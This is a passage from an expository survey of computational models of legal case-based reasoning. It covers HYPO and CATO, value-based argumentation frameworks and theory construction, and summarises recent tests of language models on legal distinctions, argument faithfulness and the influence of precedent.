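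CATO gets closer to a judgment, but its hierarchy shows only that one factor could substitute for another, not that the substitute is good enough. In the example of downplaying, the plaintiff could fairly argue that publishing a secret destroys it, while revealing it to one negotiating partner may not. Both factors count against his efforts to maintain secrecy, but CATO can't compare how much each one counts. A judge would need to ask what the law is meant to require of people with secrets to protect, which is a question about values.

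### Testing language models on distinctions

The old programs need a person to write down the factors and the hierarchy, and few people still build legal systems that way. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls such knowledge-based models "passé" but argues that their argument schemes can still guide prompts for language models. The schemes also make it easier to test the language models, because a conventional program can work out the correct answer.

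*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* uses CATO's hierarchy in this way. The researchers generated pairs of imaginary cases with four factors each and tested models in three stages, with 253 instances at each stage. At stage 1, a model had to list all the distinctions between the two cases. At stage 2, it received one distinction and the hierarchy, and had to determine whether a side could emphasise or downplay that distinction. At stage 3, it had to find all the significant distinctions. An answer at stage 1 or 3 counted as correct only if the whole list was right.

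The rules for stages 2 and 3 also distinguish strong links in the hierarchy from weak ones. A factor's support for an abstract factor is weak if any link on the path between them is weak. An opposing factor in the same case blocks weak support if its own path is strong. The models all date from mid-2025:

| Model | Stage 1 (%) | Stage 2 (%) | Stage 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 |
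| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking version | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

The strict scoring explains part of the drop at stage 3, since one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong, but it can't easily explain all of it. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged each of eight distinctions correctly 92 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would have got the full list right about half the time, but it scored 23 percent. Either the stage 3 cases were harder, or keeping track of several distinctions at once made the model worse at judging each one.

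In one error at stage 3, the model gpt-oss-120b classified a distinction about identical products (F18) as significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same legal issues. It missed a factor about invasive techniques (F22), which supported one of those issues by a different route through the hierarchy.

The paper's title refers to the finding that models often wrote longer reasoning when they got the answer wrong. At stage 2, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. The paper calls this pattern consistent, but in its own figures Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens on right answers at both stages. Models probably reason longer and make more mistakes on difficult instances, so the pattern doesn't show that extra thinking does harm. Results from the two versions of Qwen3 suggest that thinking helps a great deal.

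These scores measure how well a model follows an explicit set of rules, and the program that marked the answers follows them perfectly. A language model that can run such a program doesn't need to trace the hierarchy itself. Models have also improved considerably since mid-2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

### Testing language models on three-ply arguments

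In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked language models to write the whole exchange. Each model received the factors of a new case and two precedents, then argued as plaintiff, as defendant and again as plaintiff. A separate model, GPT-4.1, listed the factors each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared its list with the factors originally supplied. They ran eight models in May 2025 on 90 artificial sets of three cases, 30 for each of three tests.

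In the standard test, the plaintiff's precedent came first and the defendant's second. Another test reversed the order, so the model had to work out which precedent helped which side. On both tests, all eight models scored above 90 percent for avoiding invented factors, and GPT-4o scored 99.6 percent on the standard one. In most of the rare errors, a model assigned a real factor to the wrong case.

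The models were worse at using all the available factors. GPT-4o mentioned 85 percent of them in the standard test, and GPT-4o-mini 42 percent. A perfect argument can score below 100 percent, because the measure counts every factor in all three cases and the template doesn't use some of them. Still, the researchers found arguments that left out factors the plaintiff shared with a winning precedent, which any advocate would want to mention.

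The last test used precedents that shared no factors with the new case. The prompt included an instruction to report this and stop. GPT-4o did so in 87 percent of the cases, Qwen-QwQ-32B in 57 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 50 percent, DeepSeek's distilled 70B model in 23 percent and Llama 3 70B in 3 percent. The other three models never stopped. In one case, the DeepSeek model's reasoning included the instruction to stop if there were no common factors, but the model then listed two that did not exist.

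More often, the models that carried on cited real factors. GPT-4o, for example, argued that the defendant's deception and invasive techniques favoured the plaintiff. The point is sensible, but the precedents don't support it. Such an argument could mislead a judge more easily than an invented fact, because each statement about the cases is true and only the claim that they are comparable is wrong.

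Adding a reviewer seems to help. Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, gave the same task to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 4 models. One agent checked each argument against the factor lists and could stop the system, and another improved the writing. This setup abstained more reliably than a single model or two models arguing without review. It also invented fewer factors and used more of the real ones.

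### Past cases that nobody has coded

Both sets of tests give the models ready-made factors, but most real case files contain only text. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried to identify the factors in past cases only as a new case required them. They used credit card applications, with five factors in favour of approval, such as a stable job, and five against, such as missed payments.

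The formal method they started from has a default outcome, such as rejection. It ignores past cases that contain any factor missing from the new application. A remaining case with the opposite outcome attacks the default. Another can attack that case if it has all the same factors, at least one more, and a different outcome. The application gets the default outcome if the default survives these attacks.

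For example, suppose the bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history but approved another with a limited credit history, a low income and a long, stable employment history. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The method excludes the approval because the new applicant lacks two of its factors, and it rejects the application.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues assigned a language model agent to each past case. Each agent read the description, decided whether the new applicant's factors covered it, and extracted the factors that applied. The formal method then decided the outcome. The researchers compared this hybrid with a single prompt containing all the cases, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They ran 50 test sets, each with ten past cases and five new ones.

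With GPT-4o and new applications that had all ten factors, the hybrid matched the formal method's answer 98 percent of the time when the default was rejection and 96 percent when it was approval, compared with 28 and 80 percent for the best single prompt. With six factors, the hybrid's scores fell to 24 and 46 percent, below the single prompt's best scores of 64 and 60 percent.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows, but their design allows another explanation. The hybrid did best when the application had all ten factors, which removed the hardest step, deciding which past cases are relevant. Such an application covers every possible past case, so an agent that always answers "relevant" is always right. With six factors, only about one past case in sixteen is relevant, and the agents answered "relevant" too often.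 The scores also don't show whether any of the decisions were sensible, because they measure agreement with the formal method, and the researchers assigned outcomes at random to past cases with factors on both sides.

### How past cases sway current models

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar benefits. Each request came with a written policy and three nearly identical past cases. The researchers could change the recorded decisions while leaving the facts alone, or change the facts and remove the decisions.

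Switching the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised approvals by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did not clearly raise approvals for GPT-6.1 Terra or for the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome reduced the effect to 22 points.

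The facts of past cases affected all six Claude and GPT models even when no decisions were attached. The models approved a new request less often, by 13 to 41 points, when the facts of the past cases called for approval. DeepSeek showed the same tendency. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request all six times when the past complaints were weak, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. It refused all six times when they were serious, such as no running water at all, which made the guest's problem look minor by comparison.

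HYPO could not make that mistake, because neither side can cite a case that has no outcome. A claimant's win in a strong case shows that strong claims succeed, but not whether a weaker one should.

It is harder to judge the largest models, which ignored recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues told them to apply the written criteria, so it was correct to ignore decisions that might be mistaken. A common law court must follow or distinguish its precedents, so ignoring them there would be a fault. The experiment did not test whether these models would behave differently if told that past decisions were binding.

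## The values that factors serve and the audiences that rank them

HYPO and CATO can show how two cases differ, but they can't explain why one factor should outweigh another. Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, made this criticism in 1993 in a conference paper subtitled *The Missing Link*. Bench-Capon retraces their argument in *The Missing Link Revisited*. Berman and Hafner wrote out a HYPO-style exchange about *Young*, with *Pierson* and *Keeble* as the precedents. The exchange gives a judge no reason to follow one precedent rather than the other.

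Stricter logic does not decide *Young*. In 1998 Prakken and Sartor showed how to turn each precedent into a rule for each side and a priority between the two rules. But the priority that the plaintiff in *Young* needs is consistent with *Pierson* and *Keeble*, and so is the one that the defendant needs.

Comparing facts without knowing why they matter can also mislead. Bench-Capon (2001), in *Truth and Consequence*, repeats an example that Berman and Hafner took from GREBE, a program that reasoned about compensation for injuries at work. In one of the program's precedents, someone won compensation after being hurt while fetching iced water for workers at an oil drilling site. GREBE used this precedent to support a teacher who was collecting sandwiches for her lunch, but treated the argument as weaker because the school was not especially hot. Heat mattered at the drilling site because it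 made iced water necessary for the work, but it is irrelevant to collecting sandwiches.

### Linking factors to values

Berman and Hafner's remedy was to record, with each factor, the legal purpose that makes it matter. They found these purposes in the judges' opinions, such as Tompkins's concern for certainty in *Pierson*. In the report of *Keeble* that they used, Holt wanted to encourage a trade "whereby the markets of the nation may be furnished". Later researchers reduced the purposes to three values: property, productivity (useful economic activity), and less litigation.

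| Factor | Favours | Value served by deciding for that side |
|---|---|---|
| No possession | Defendant | Less litigation |
| Own land | Plaintiff | Property |
| Plaintiff's livelihood | Plaintiff | Productivity |
| Defendant's livelihood | Defendant | Productivity |

The links also show how factors combine. Suppose a plaintiff earns his living from an activity and has won a medal for it. Both facts suggest that the activity is worth encouraging, so together they strengthen a single argument. Livelihood and land ownership serve different values, so they give the plaintiff two separate arguments, and he can still rely on one if the other fails.

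It is not always clear whether a factor serves a particular value. Wild animals wander, so owning a pond may not give anyone a right to the ducks on it. *The Missing Link Revisited* imagines a case in which a professional hunter kills ducks on someone else's pond and the owner, who makes no money from them, sues. Bench-Capon ranks property first, then productivity, then less litigation. On that ranking, the owner wins if owning the land serves property; otherwise the hunter wins, because only his livelihood is at stake and the owner never possessed the ducks. The two sides could therefore agree on the ranking and still disagree about the verdict. None of the three real cases settles whether owning land serves property, because in each of them the side favoured by the status of the land won.

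### Inferring a ranking from a decision

Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Values in legal case-based reasoning*, give the inference from a decision to a value preference as a short scheme:

- Deciding the precedent for one side promotes a first set of values.
- Deciding it for the other side promotes a second set.
- The court decided for the first side.
- Therefore the first set is preferred to the second.

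A companion scheme runs the other way. If deciding a new case for one side promotes the preferred set, the court should decide for that side. Applied to the wild animal cases, the two schemes give these results:

| Case | Values for the plaintiff | Values for the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | None | Less litigation | Defendant won; no conflict of values to learn from |
| *Keeble* | Productivity, property | Less litigation | Plaintiff won; productivity and property together outrank less litigation |
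| *Young* | Productivity | Productivity, less litigation | Defendant should win, because he has the same value and one more |

This lets a precedent bear on a case with quite different factors. Suppose a farmer is driving rabbits out of her rented field to save her crop when a neighbour spitefully lets them escape. No precedent has weighed a lease or a threatened crop against a lack of possession. But if the lease serves property and saving the crop serves productivity, *Keeble* supports the farmer, because she has the same values on her side as Keeble had and the neighbour has only the value of less litigation.

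Values also make the number of possible comparisons manageable. With five values, each side can have any of 32 combinations, so about a thousand cases could in principle justify every comparison, as Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues point out in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values* (2013). Comparing combinations of CATO's 26 factors would require tens of millions of cases. The advantage shrinks quickly if a program must also record how strongly each factor promotes its value.

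What we learn from a precedent depends on which factors the analyst has listed. If saving a crop serves productivity, so does killing the foxes that ruin farmers, which was Livingston's point in *Pierson*. Productivity then supports Post's claim, and his defeat shows that less litigation outranks productivity. This is consistent with *Keeble* only if Keeble needed property as well as productivity to win.

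Researchers disagree about how to rank these values. In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon reads Holt's words as showing that livelihood was decisive, and so ranks productivity above less litigation. In *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2009), Bench-Capon and Modgil have Keeble win because he owned the pond, and they rank clear law, their name for roughly the same value as less litigation, above economic activity. A commercial fisherman at sea whose catch is driven away by a holidaymaker has only productivity on his side, so he would win under the first ranking and lose under the second. The first ranking fits Holt's stated reason better, because Holt spoke of hindering a man's livelihood. But Holt also required the hindrance to be violent or malicious, and the simple mapping has no factor for malice.

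### Arguing about values step by step

Prakken gave Berman and Hafner's idea a logical form in *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002). "Teleological" means concerned with purposes. He kept the 1998 logic of rules and priorities. According to *Truth and Consequence*, which describes an earlier draft, he added statements linking rules to values, an ordering of the values, and a way of comparing the values that conflicting rules promote. The parties can then argue for an outcome because it advances certain values, compare conflicting precedents by the values at stake, and debate whether a distinction matters. The temperature of the teacher's school would be irrelevant, because no value depends on it.

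The 2013 schemes break the reasoning into smaller moves and express them in ASPIC+, the formal system that researchers had already used for CATO's arguments. One scheme decides a case by comparing a value on each side, and others establish which values a decision promotes and which value a precedent favours. A further scheme lets an opponent object that the comparison used the wrong value because a better one was available. In *Young*, the argument goes like this:

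1. The plaintiff argues that deciding for him promotes productivity, while deciding for the defendant promotes less litigation. He cites *Keeble* to show that productivity is preferred.
2. The defendant replies that deciding for him promotes productivity too. By the plaintiff's own ranking this is the better of the defendant's two values, so the plaintiff has compared his case with the weaker one.
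3. Since productivity is on both sides, it cancels out. The defendant still has less litigation and the plaintiff has nothing, so the defendant should win.

Bench-Capon and colleagues ignore who owned the land in the example, so *Keeble* can support productivity alone at the first step. The defendant's answer would work even if they considered ownership, because he has everything the plaintiff has.

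The last step also relies on a rule for comparing sets of values, which is to remove the values both sides share and then compare the highest-ranked value left on each side. This rule suits a law with one overriding purpose, such as trade secrets law if it exists mainly to encourage innovation. If trade secrets law is meant to balance innovation against competition, two lower-ranked values might together outweigh a higher-ranked one. A program could then count the values on each side and use the ranking only to break ties. The schemes work with either rule, so whoever builds the program must choose a rule and supply a ranking.

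### Perelman's audience

The philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, contrasted argument with mathematical proof. A valid proof compels everyone who follows it, but an argument about what to do is more or less persuasive depending on the people it addresses, whom Perelman called its audience. Two people can agree about the facts and reason logically, yet reach different decisions because they care about different things.

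Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), illustrates this with the debate about taxes. Some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. The two groups may agree that each policy would have its intended effect and that both values are good, but still disagree about taxes because they rank the values differently.

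A judge has to persuade the parties, other judges and the public. Bench-Capon and Sartor (2000), in *Using values and theories to resolve disagreement in law*, treat the community subject to the law as the audience. They consider Berman and Hafner's purposes effectively the same as Perelman's values, because a law's purpose is typically to promote something this community values.

### Value-based argumentation frameworks

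Bench-Capon turned the idea of an audience into mathematics by extending a model that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's model ignores what arguments say and records only which arguments attack which others. It can identify the positions that a person could consistently defend, but when there are several it often gives no reason to choose between them. A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

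- a finite set of arguments;
- a relation that specifies which arguments attack which others;
- a set of values;
- a function, written *val*, that assigns to each argument the one value that accepting it would promote or defend;
- a set of audiences, one for each possible ranking of the values.

Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank *val*(B) above *val*(A). An attack can therefore fail for some audiences, but it succeeds for all of them if the two arguments have the same value. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first, so nobody can reject an established fact by preferring another value.

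A position for an audience is a set of arguments that meets three conditions: no member defeats another, the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members, and no further arguments can be added without breaking either of the first two conditions. An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every position for every audience. It is subjectively acceptable if it belongs to a position for at least one audience but is not objectively acceptable. It is indefensible if it belongs to no position for any audience.

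A moral example shows how people who rank values differently can agree. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and he takes some from Carla's house to save his life. One argument, based on life, is that he was justified. A second, based on property, is that he infringed Carla's rights, which attacks the first. A third, also based on property, is that he has not infringed them if he compensates her, which attacks the second. The third argument defeats the second for everyone, because the two share a value and nothing attacks the third. Every audience therefore accepts that Hal may take the insulin and that he must compensate Carla.

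The legal scholar George Christie argued that Hal should not have to pay. Since nobody should die for being poor, Hal could take the insulin without paying if he had no money, and he should not owe more if he were richer. This argument promotes the value of life and attacks the demand for compensation. Only audiences that put property above life still insist on payment, but all audiences accept that Hal may take the insulin. A judge could use such a framework to see which parts of a dispute depend on a choice between values.

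### *Young* as three arguments

A small framework for *Young* needs only three arguments:

- The defendant should win because the plaintiff had no possession (less litigation).
- The plaintiff should win because he was earning a living (productivity).
- The defendant should win because he too was earning a living (productivity).

The plaintiff's argument attacks both of the defendant's, and both attack it, because they support opposite verdicts.

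If an audience ranks reducing litigation first, the argument from possession defeats the plaintiff's argument and survives the plaintiff's attack. No other argument can defend the plaintiff's argument, so the defendant wins.

For an audience that puts productivity first, the plaintiff's argument from livelihood defeats the defendant's argument from possession. But the defendant also argues from livelihood, and because the two livelihood arguments promote the same value, each defeats the other. This audience can therefore defend either the plaintiff's argument alone or both of the defendant's, since the defendant's livelihood argument defeats the only argument that defeats possession. Its ranking of values does not decide between the two sides.

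The 2013 schemes gave the defendant a clear win because the shared value cancelled out. A value-based framework cannot cancel a shared value this way, because it compares arguments in pairs and gives each argument a single value. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends the framework so that an argument can promote several values. If the defendant's two reasons formed one argument, an audience could compare productivity plus less litigation with productivity alone, which would favour the defendant.

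Bench-Capon's model guarantees a single position for each audience only when no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that promote the same value. The two arguments from livelihood form such a circle. He regards these circles as a sign of flawed reasoning and thinks people should resolve the dilemma before they argue about values. This is hard to do in *Young*, where two men really were competing for the same catch.

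Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* (2005), put *Young* into a larger framework with 24 arguments from seven cases. Four of the arguments form a circle, each attacking the next:

- The plaintiff had made an effort that promised success (clear law).
- The plaintiff did not have possession (clear law).
- The defendant's competition was unfair (economic activity).
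- The defendant was competing with the plaintiff (economic activity).

The last attacks the first. Within this circle, the plaintiff's two arguments, from his effort and from unfair competition, are acceptable to every audience. If clear law ranks first, the attack on the effort argument fails. That argument then defeats the argument from possession, the only one attacking the unfair competition argument. If economic activity ranks first, the attack on the unfair competition argument fails, and that argument defeats the only one attacking the effort argument. So the plaintiff should win on either ranking, but he lost.

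Bench-Capon and colleagues explain the result by adding a reason the court gave, that Parliament rather than the courts should decide what counts as unfair competition. This introduces a new value, that courts should not make law. If an audience ranks this value above economic activity, the argument about unfairness fails and the circle breaks. If the audience also accepts the ruling in *Pierson* that pursuit alone is not enough, the defendant wins.

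So the same lawsuit ends in a win for the defendant, a tie or a win for the plaintiff, depending on which arguments the analyst includes and how the model combines them. A machine judge that ranked the values correctly could still reach the wrong verdict by leaving out an argument.

### Where the ranking comes from

A value-based framework applies a ranking of values but gives no reason to adopt it. Bench-Capon raises this problem himself in *Truth and Consequence*. He had criticised earlier models for leaving the preference between factors arbitrary, and a preference between values might be just as arbitrary.

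He answers that judges are supposed to hold their society's values and that public criticism should correct them when they fall behind. He thinks this also explains why people dislike the idea of a computer judge. A machine could apply the law, but in his view reflecting a community's values "requires that the life of the community be lived". This objection is stronger against a machine that chooses its own ranking of values than against one that takes its ranking from people, though someone would still have to notice when that ranking had gone out of date.

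Bench-Capon and Modgil try to bring the ranking into the argument. In their extended framework, an argument can attack an attack. For example, an argument for ranking property above clear law blocks the attack of a clear-law argument on a property argument. Each audience also becomes an argument that others can attack. Their model of the wild animal cases has five values and therefore 120 possible rankings. They offer four arguments for narrowing these down:

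- Economic benefit outranks mere usefulness, because it is tangible and measurable.
- Clear law outranks economic activity, because unclear law would cause a flood of lawsuits where no specific legal right is at stake.
- Property outranks clear law, because courts must apply the specific legislation that protects it.
- The principle that courts should not make law comes first, because judges must respect the constitutional limits on their power.

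Only one ranking survives all four, and it puts the limits on courts first, followed by property, clear law, economic activity and useful activity. Bench-Capon and Modgil then consider the objection that people should be as free to enjoy the fruits of their labour as the fruits of their property, which would put economic activity above clear law. They answer that the law has long protected property specifically but not labour, so a judge who treated the two alike would be making law.

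That answer depends on a restrained view of the judge's role, which is disputed. Livingston, in his dissent in *Pierson*, claimed the right "to establish a rule for ourselves" rather than follow Justinian. Christie examined the question at length and found no conclusive case for either view. The extended framework makes the reasons for a ranking explicit and lets an opponent attack them, which improves on an unexplained list. But people must supply those reasons, and they can still disagree about them.

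### When judges do not state their values

One objection is that judges seldom say which values they are ranking, so a researcher who extracts a ranking from their decisions may be inventing it. *Truth and Consequence* asks whether judges debate the ranking of purposes and answers "not explicitly".

Judges often name the purposes, at least in hard cases. Tompkins and Holt did, and so did several justices in *Furman v Georgia*, the 1972 decision in which the US Supreme Court effectively struck down the death penalty. Justices Brennan and Marshall relied on human dignity and Justice Douglas on equal treatment. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that he would vote against the death penalty as a legislator but that a judge should not abolish it. He came close to explicitly ranking the limits on courts above the values that persuaded him personally. Judges are less explicit in most judgments,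 and famous cases are a poor guide to routine ones.

The inference scheme works from the outcome and the values linked to the factors, so it does not need an explicit statement from the judge. But different reasons can lead to the same outcome, so the outcome alone may not show which reason a judge had. The 2005 paper also reconstructs *Pierson* as a debate among four software agents with different beliefs and values. Two find for Post, one because hunting foxes benefits the public and the other because Pierson interfered maliciously.

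An inferred ranking is therefore weak evidence of what a judge was thinking. It is more useful as a proposed justification, a ranking under which the decision would make sense. Judges already have to justify their decisions in a similar way. Bench-Capon says a judge's preference for one argument should be "rational, or at least capable of rationalization", since the judge has to defend it to others. It is easy to propose a justification for one decision, so a ranking deserves more trust if it also explains the court's other decisions.

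## Building a theory from cases: the Bench-Capon and Sartor model

The model that Bench-Capon and Sartor published in 2003 requires each party to show where its ranking of values comes from, because a ranking is easy to assert. Each party must put forward a whole theory of the relevant law, listing the past cases it covers, the factors that matter, the rules built from those factors, and the preferences that settle conflicts between rules. The theory must also produce the outcome the party wants in the new case. The opponent answers with a rival theory, usually one that adds something the first party left out. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this the theory construction approach.

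In an early version of the model, from 2000, Bench-Capon and Sartor explained that they work with whole theories because a court decides a case in the context of past decisions, and its own decision becomes part of the context for later ones. Programs like HYPO lose much of this context because they only test whether one bundle of factors is closer to the new case than another. A party who offers a theory has to say what the past cases stand for and accept what that implies for future cases.

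### The shared background

Both parties draw on the same material, which Bench-Capon and Sartor call the background. It contains cases, factors, outcomes and values, along with descriptions that link them. In the wild animal cases, the two possible outcomes are that the plaintiff has a legal remedy or that he has none. The four factors are the plaintiff's livelihood, the plaintiff's own land, the plaintiff's lack of possession and the defendant's livelihood. The three values are property, productivity and less litigation.

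A factor description is a triple ⟨f, o, v⟩, where f is a factor, o is the outcome it favours, and v is the value that this outcome promotes when the factor is present. One example is ⟨own land, plaintiff wins, property⟩. For simplicity, each factor has only one value.

Such a triple combines a judgment that the value is worth promoting with a factual claim that deciding this way promotes it. The factual claim can stop being true. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest that hunting once added to productivity but may now reduce it, for instance by harming wildlife tourism businesses. Courts could then decide two cases with the same factors differently without changing their values. The basic model has no dates, so it cannot represent such a change.

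A case description is also a triple, consisting of a name, a set of factors and an outcome:

- *Pierson*: no possession; the defendant won.
- *Keeble*: plaintiff's livelihood, own land, no possession; the plaintiff won.
- *Young*: plaintiff's livelihood, no possession, defendant's livelihood; either outcome.

Bench-Capon and Sartor treat *Young* as the current, undecided case. The background therefore contains two versions of it, one for each possible outcome, and each party picks the version it wants.

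### Rules and the values behind them

A rule is a pair ⟨F, o⟩, where F is a set of factors that all favour the outcome o. A rule with only one factor is called primitive. The factors in a rule may serve different values, and a function called *rval* collects these into a set. The four factors allow six rules:

| Rule | Values it promotes (*rval*) |
|---|---|
| Plaintiff's livelihood → plaintiff | Productivity |
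| Own land → plaintiff | Property |
| Plaintiff's livelihood + own land → plaintiff | Productivity, property |
| No possession → defendant | Less litigation |
| Defendant's livelihood → defendant | Productivity |
| No possession + defendant's livelihood → defendant | Less litigation, productivity |

All of these rules are defeasible. One rule attacks another if they have opposite outcomes. A rule r1 defeats a rule r2 if r1 attacks r2 and the theory contains no preference for r2 over r1. Two conflicting rules with no preference between them therefore defeat each other.

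A theory can rank rules, and it can also rank sets of values. In both rankings, nothing outranks itself, and if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C. One axiom connects the two rankings:

*rpref*(r1, r2) if and only if *vpref*(*rval*(r1), *rval*(r2))

One rule outranks another exactly when the set of values it promotes outranks the set the other promotes. This lets a precedent bear on a case with different factors, as *Keeble* did for the farmer with the rabbits. It also assumes that a ranking of values holds whatever facts make those values relevant. If productivity outranks reducing litigation in a duck hunter's case, it must do so in cases about every other trade.

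A theory also cannot rank two rules that promote the same values, since a set of values would then have to outrank itself. For example, neither the plaintiff's livelihood nor the defendant's can outrank the other. For the same reason, an extra factor adds no strength to a rule that already promotes that factor's value. A plaintiff who earns his living from an activity and has won a medal for it is no better off than one who only earns his living from it. The 2000 version did let extra factors add strength, through a step that ranked a rule above any rule for the same outcome that used only some of its factors.

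### Eight ways to build a theory

Formally, a theory is a five-part structure: a set of case descriptions, a set of factor descriptions, a set of rules, a set of rule preferences and a set of value preferences. All five sets start empty. A party fills them using eight operations called constructors, each with conditions that the theory must meet beforehand and a stated effect:

1. *Include-case* adds a case description from the background. Every theory must include the current case, with the outcome its proponent wants.
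2. *Include-factor* adds a factor description and the primitive rule that goes with it. Adding a case doesn't add its factors, so a party can leave out any factor he considers irrelevant.
3. *Factors-merging* combines rules for the same outcome into one rule that requires all their factors.
4. *Rule-broadening* drops factors from a rule so that it applies to more cases. A party could also build the broader rule by merging primitive ones, but Bench-Capon and Sartor include this step because it is so common in reasoning from cases.
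5. *Preferences-from-case* ranks two conflicting rules in the way that would explain a decision, and ranks their values accordingly.
6. *Rule-preference-from-value-preference* uses a ranking of values already in the theory to rank two rules.
7. *Arbitrary-rule-preference* ranks any two rules without support from a precedent, and ranks their values accordingly.
8. *Arbitrary-value-preference* ranks one value above another without such support.

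Preferences-from-case uses past decisions to settle conflicts between rules. Suppose a theory contains two conflicting rules that both apply to a decided case, with no preference between them. The rules defeat each other, so the theory can't explain the decision. If the court was reasoning from this theory, it must have preferred the winning rule, so the party may add that preference to the theory. Bench-Capon and Sartor call this abduction, inferring an assumption because it would explain a known fact. They compare it to the way observations support a scientific theory.

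The lessons a party can draw from a precedent depend on which rules are already in his theory. He could draw any of three from *Keeble*: that livelihood outranks lack of possession, that owning the land outranks it, or only that the two together outrank it. Each would explain the decision, and the constructor permits all three. Prakken and Sartor's 1998 method would give only the last, because it puts all the winner's factors into one rule. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe that method as conservative, since it never goes beyond what the precedent definitely confirms. The 2003 model starts from bold rules with one factor each, and the parties add factors as they try to cover more cases.

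This step does not use the judge's own words. Lawyers disagree about whether a precedent stands for what the judge wrote or for whatever best explains its facts and outcome alongside other decisions. Bench-Capon and Sartor mostly take the second view, though they suggest that a fuller model could also record judges' stated rules and give credit to theories that account for them.

The formal definition of preferences-from-case is too broad. It requires only that the case be in the theory, and the theory always includes the current case, with the outcome its proponent wants. Read literally, the definition would let a party in *Young* extract the preference he needs to win from *Young* itself. Bench-Capon and Sartor clearly mean the constructor to apply only to precedents, since the accompanying text refers to decided cases and previous decisions.

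A party who needs a preference that no precedent supports must use one of the two arbitrary constructors. A preference is arbitrary if it explains no precedent and only supports the outcome the party wants in the current case. In a hard case, the winning side will often need more than the precedents. A party using these constructors must state the preference openly, so both sides can see what they disagree about. Once the court has decided, the case becomes a precedent, and preferences-from-case may then supply the same preference with support from precedent.

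Bench-Capon and Sartor programmed the constructors in Prolog, a logic programming language, and added a menu for choosing among them. The program let users build only theories that complied with the definitions. In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon describe a later tool, CATE (Case Theory Editor), which turns a finished theory into a program that can run on cases. With CATE, a person still chooses each step in building a theory. Another program, AGATHA, built theories by itself using A*, a standard search method.

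### When a theory explains a case

A theory explains a case if it meets three conditions:

- The theory includes the case with a certain outcome.
- The theory contains a rule for that outcome, and all the factors in the rule are present in the case.
- No other rule in the theory whose factors are all present in the case defeats that rule.

The same test applies to precedents and to the current case. The theory has to reproduce what the court decided in a precedent and produce the outcome the party is asking for in the current case. Factors that the party left out have no effect, even if they are present in the case, because no rule in the theory uses them.

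### *Young* as a contest between theories

Bench-Capon and Sartor work through *Young* as an exchange of theories, which they label T1 to T4. Letters mark the stages of a theory that takes several steps to build. In the table, ">" means "outranks".

| Theory | Argues for | Factors included | Value preferences | Explains *Young*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Defendant | No possession | None | Yes |
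| T2 | Plaintiff | No possession, plaintiff's livelihood | Productivity > less litigation (from *Keeble*) | Yes |
| T3b | Defendant | No possession, plaintiff's livelihood, own land | Productivity + property > less litigation (from *Keeble*) | No |
| T3c | Defendant | Same as T3b | Same as T3b, and less litigation > productivity (arbitrary) | Yes |
| T4a | Defendant | No possession, both livelihoods | Productivity > less litigation (from *Keeble*) | No |
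| T4b | Defendant | Same as T4a | Same as T4a, and productivity + less litigation > productivity (arbitrary) | Yes |

The defendant starts by citing *Pierson*. His theory, T1, has one factor (no possession) and one rule, under which the defendant wins when that factor is present. The rule applies to both *Pierson* and *Young*. Since no other rule attacks it, T1 explains both cases without any preferences.

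The plaintiff answers with *Keeble*, which T1 cannot explain because it has no rule favouring plaintiffs. In T2 he adds the plaintiff's livelihood as a factor. Two conflicting rules now apply to *Keeble*, and because Keeble won, preferences-from-case lets the plaintiff rank the livelihood rule above the possession rule. The value of productivity therefore outranks the value of less litigation. T2 still explains *Pierson*, because Post was not earning a living and only the possession rule applies. In *Young* both rules apply, the livelihood rule prevails, and the plaintiff wins.

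The defendant can use either of two facts that the plaintiff has left out: Keeble was on his own land, and the defendant in *Young* was also earning a living.

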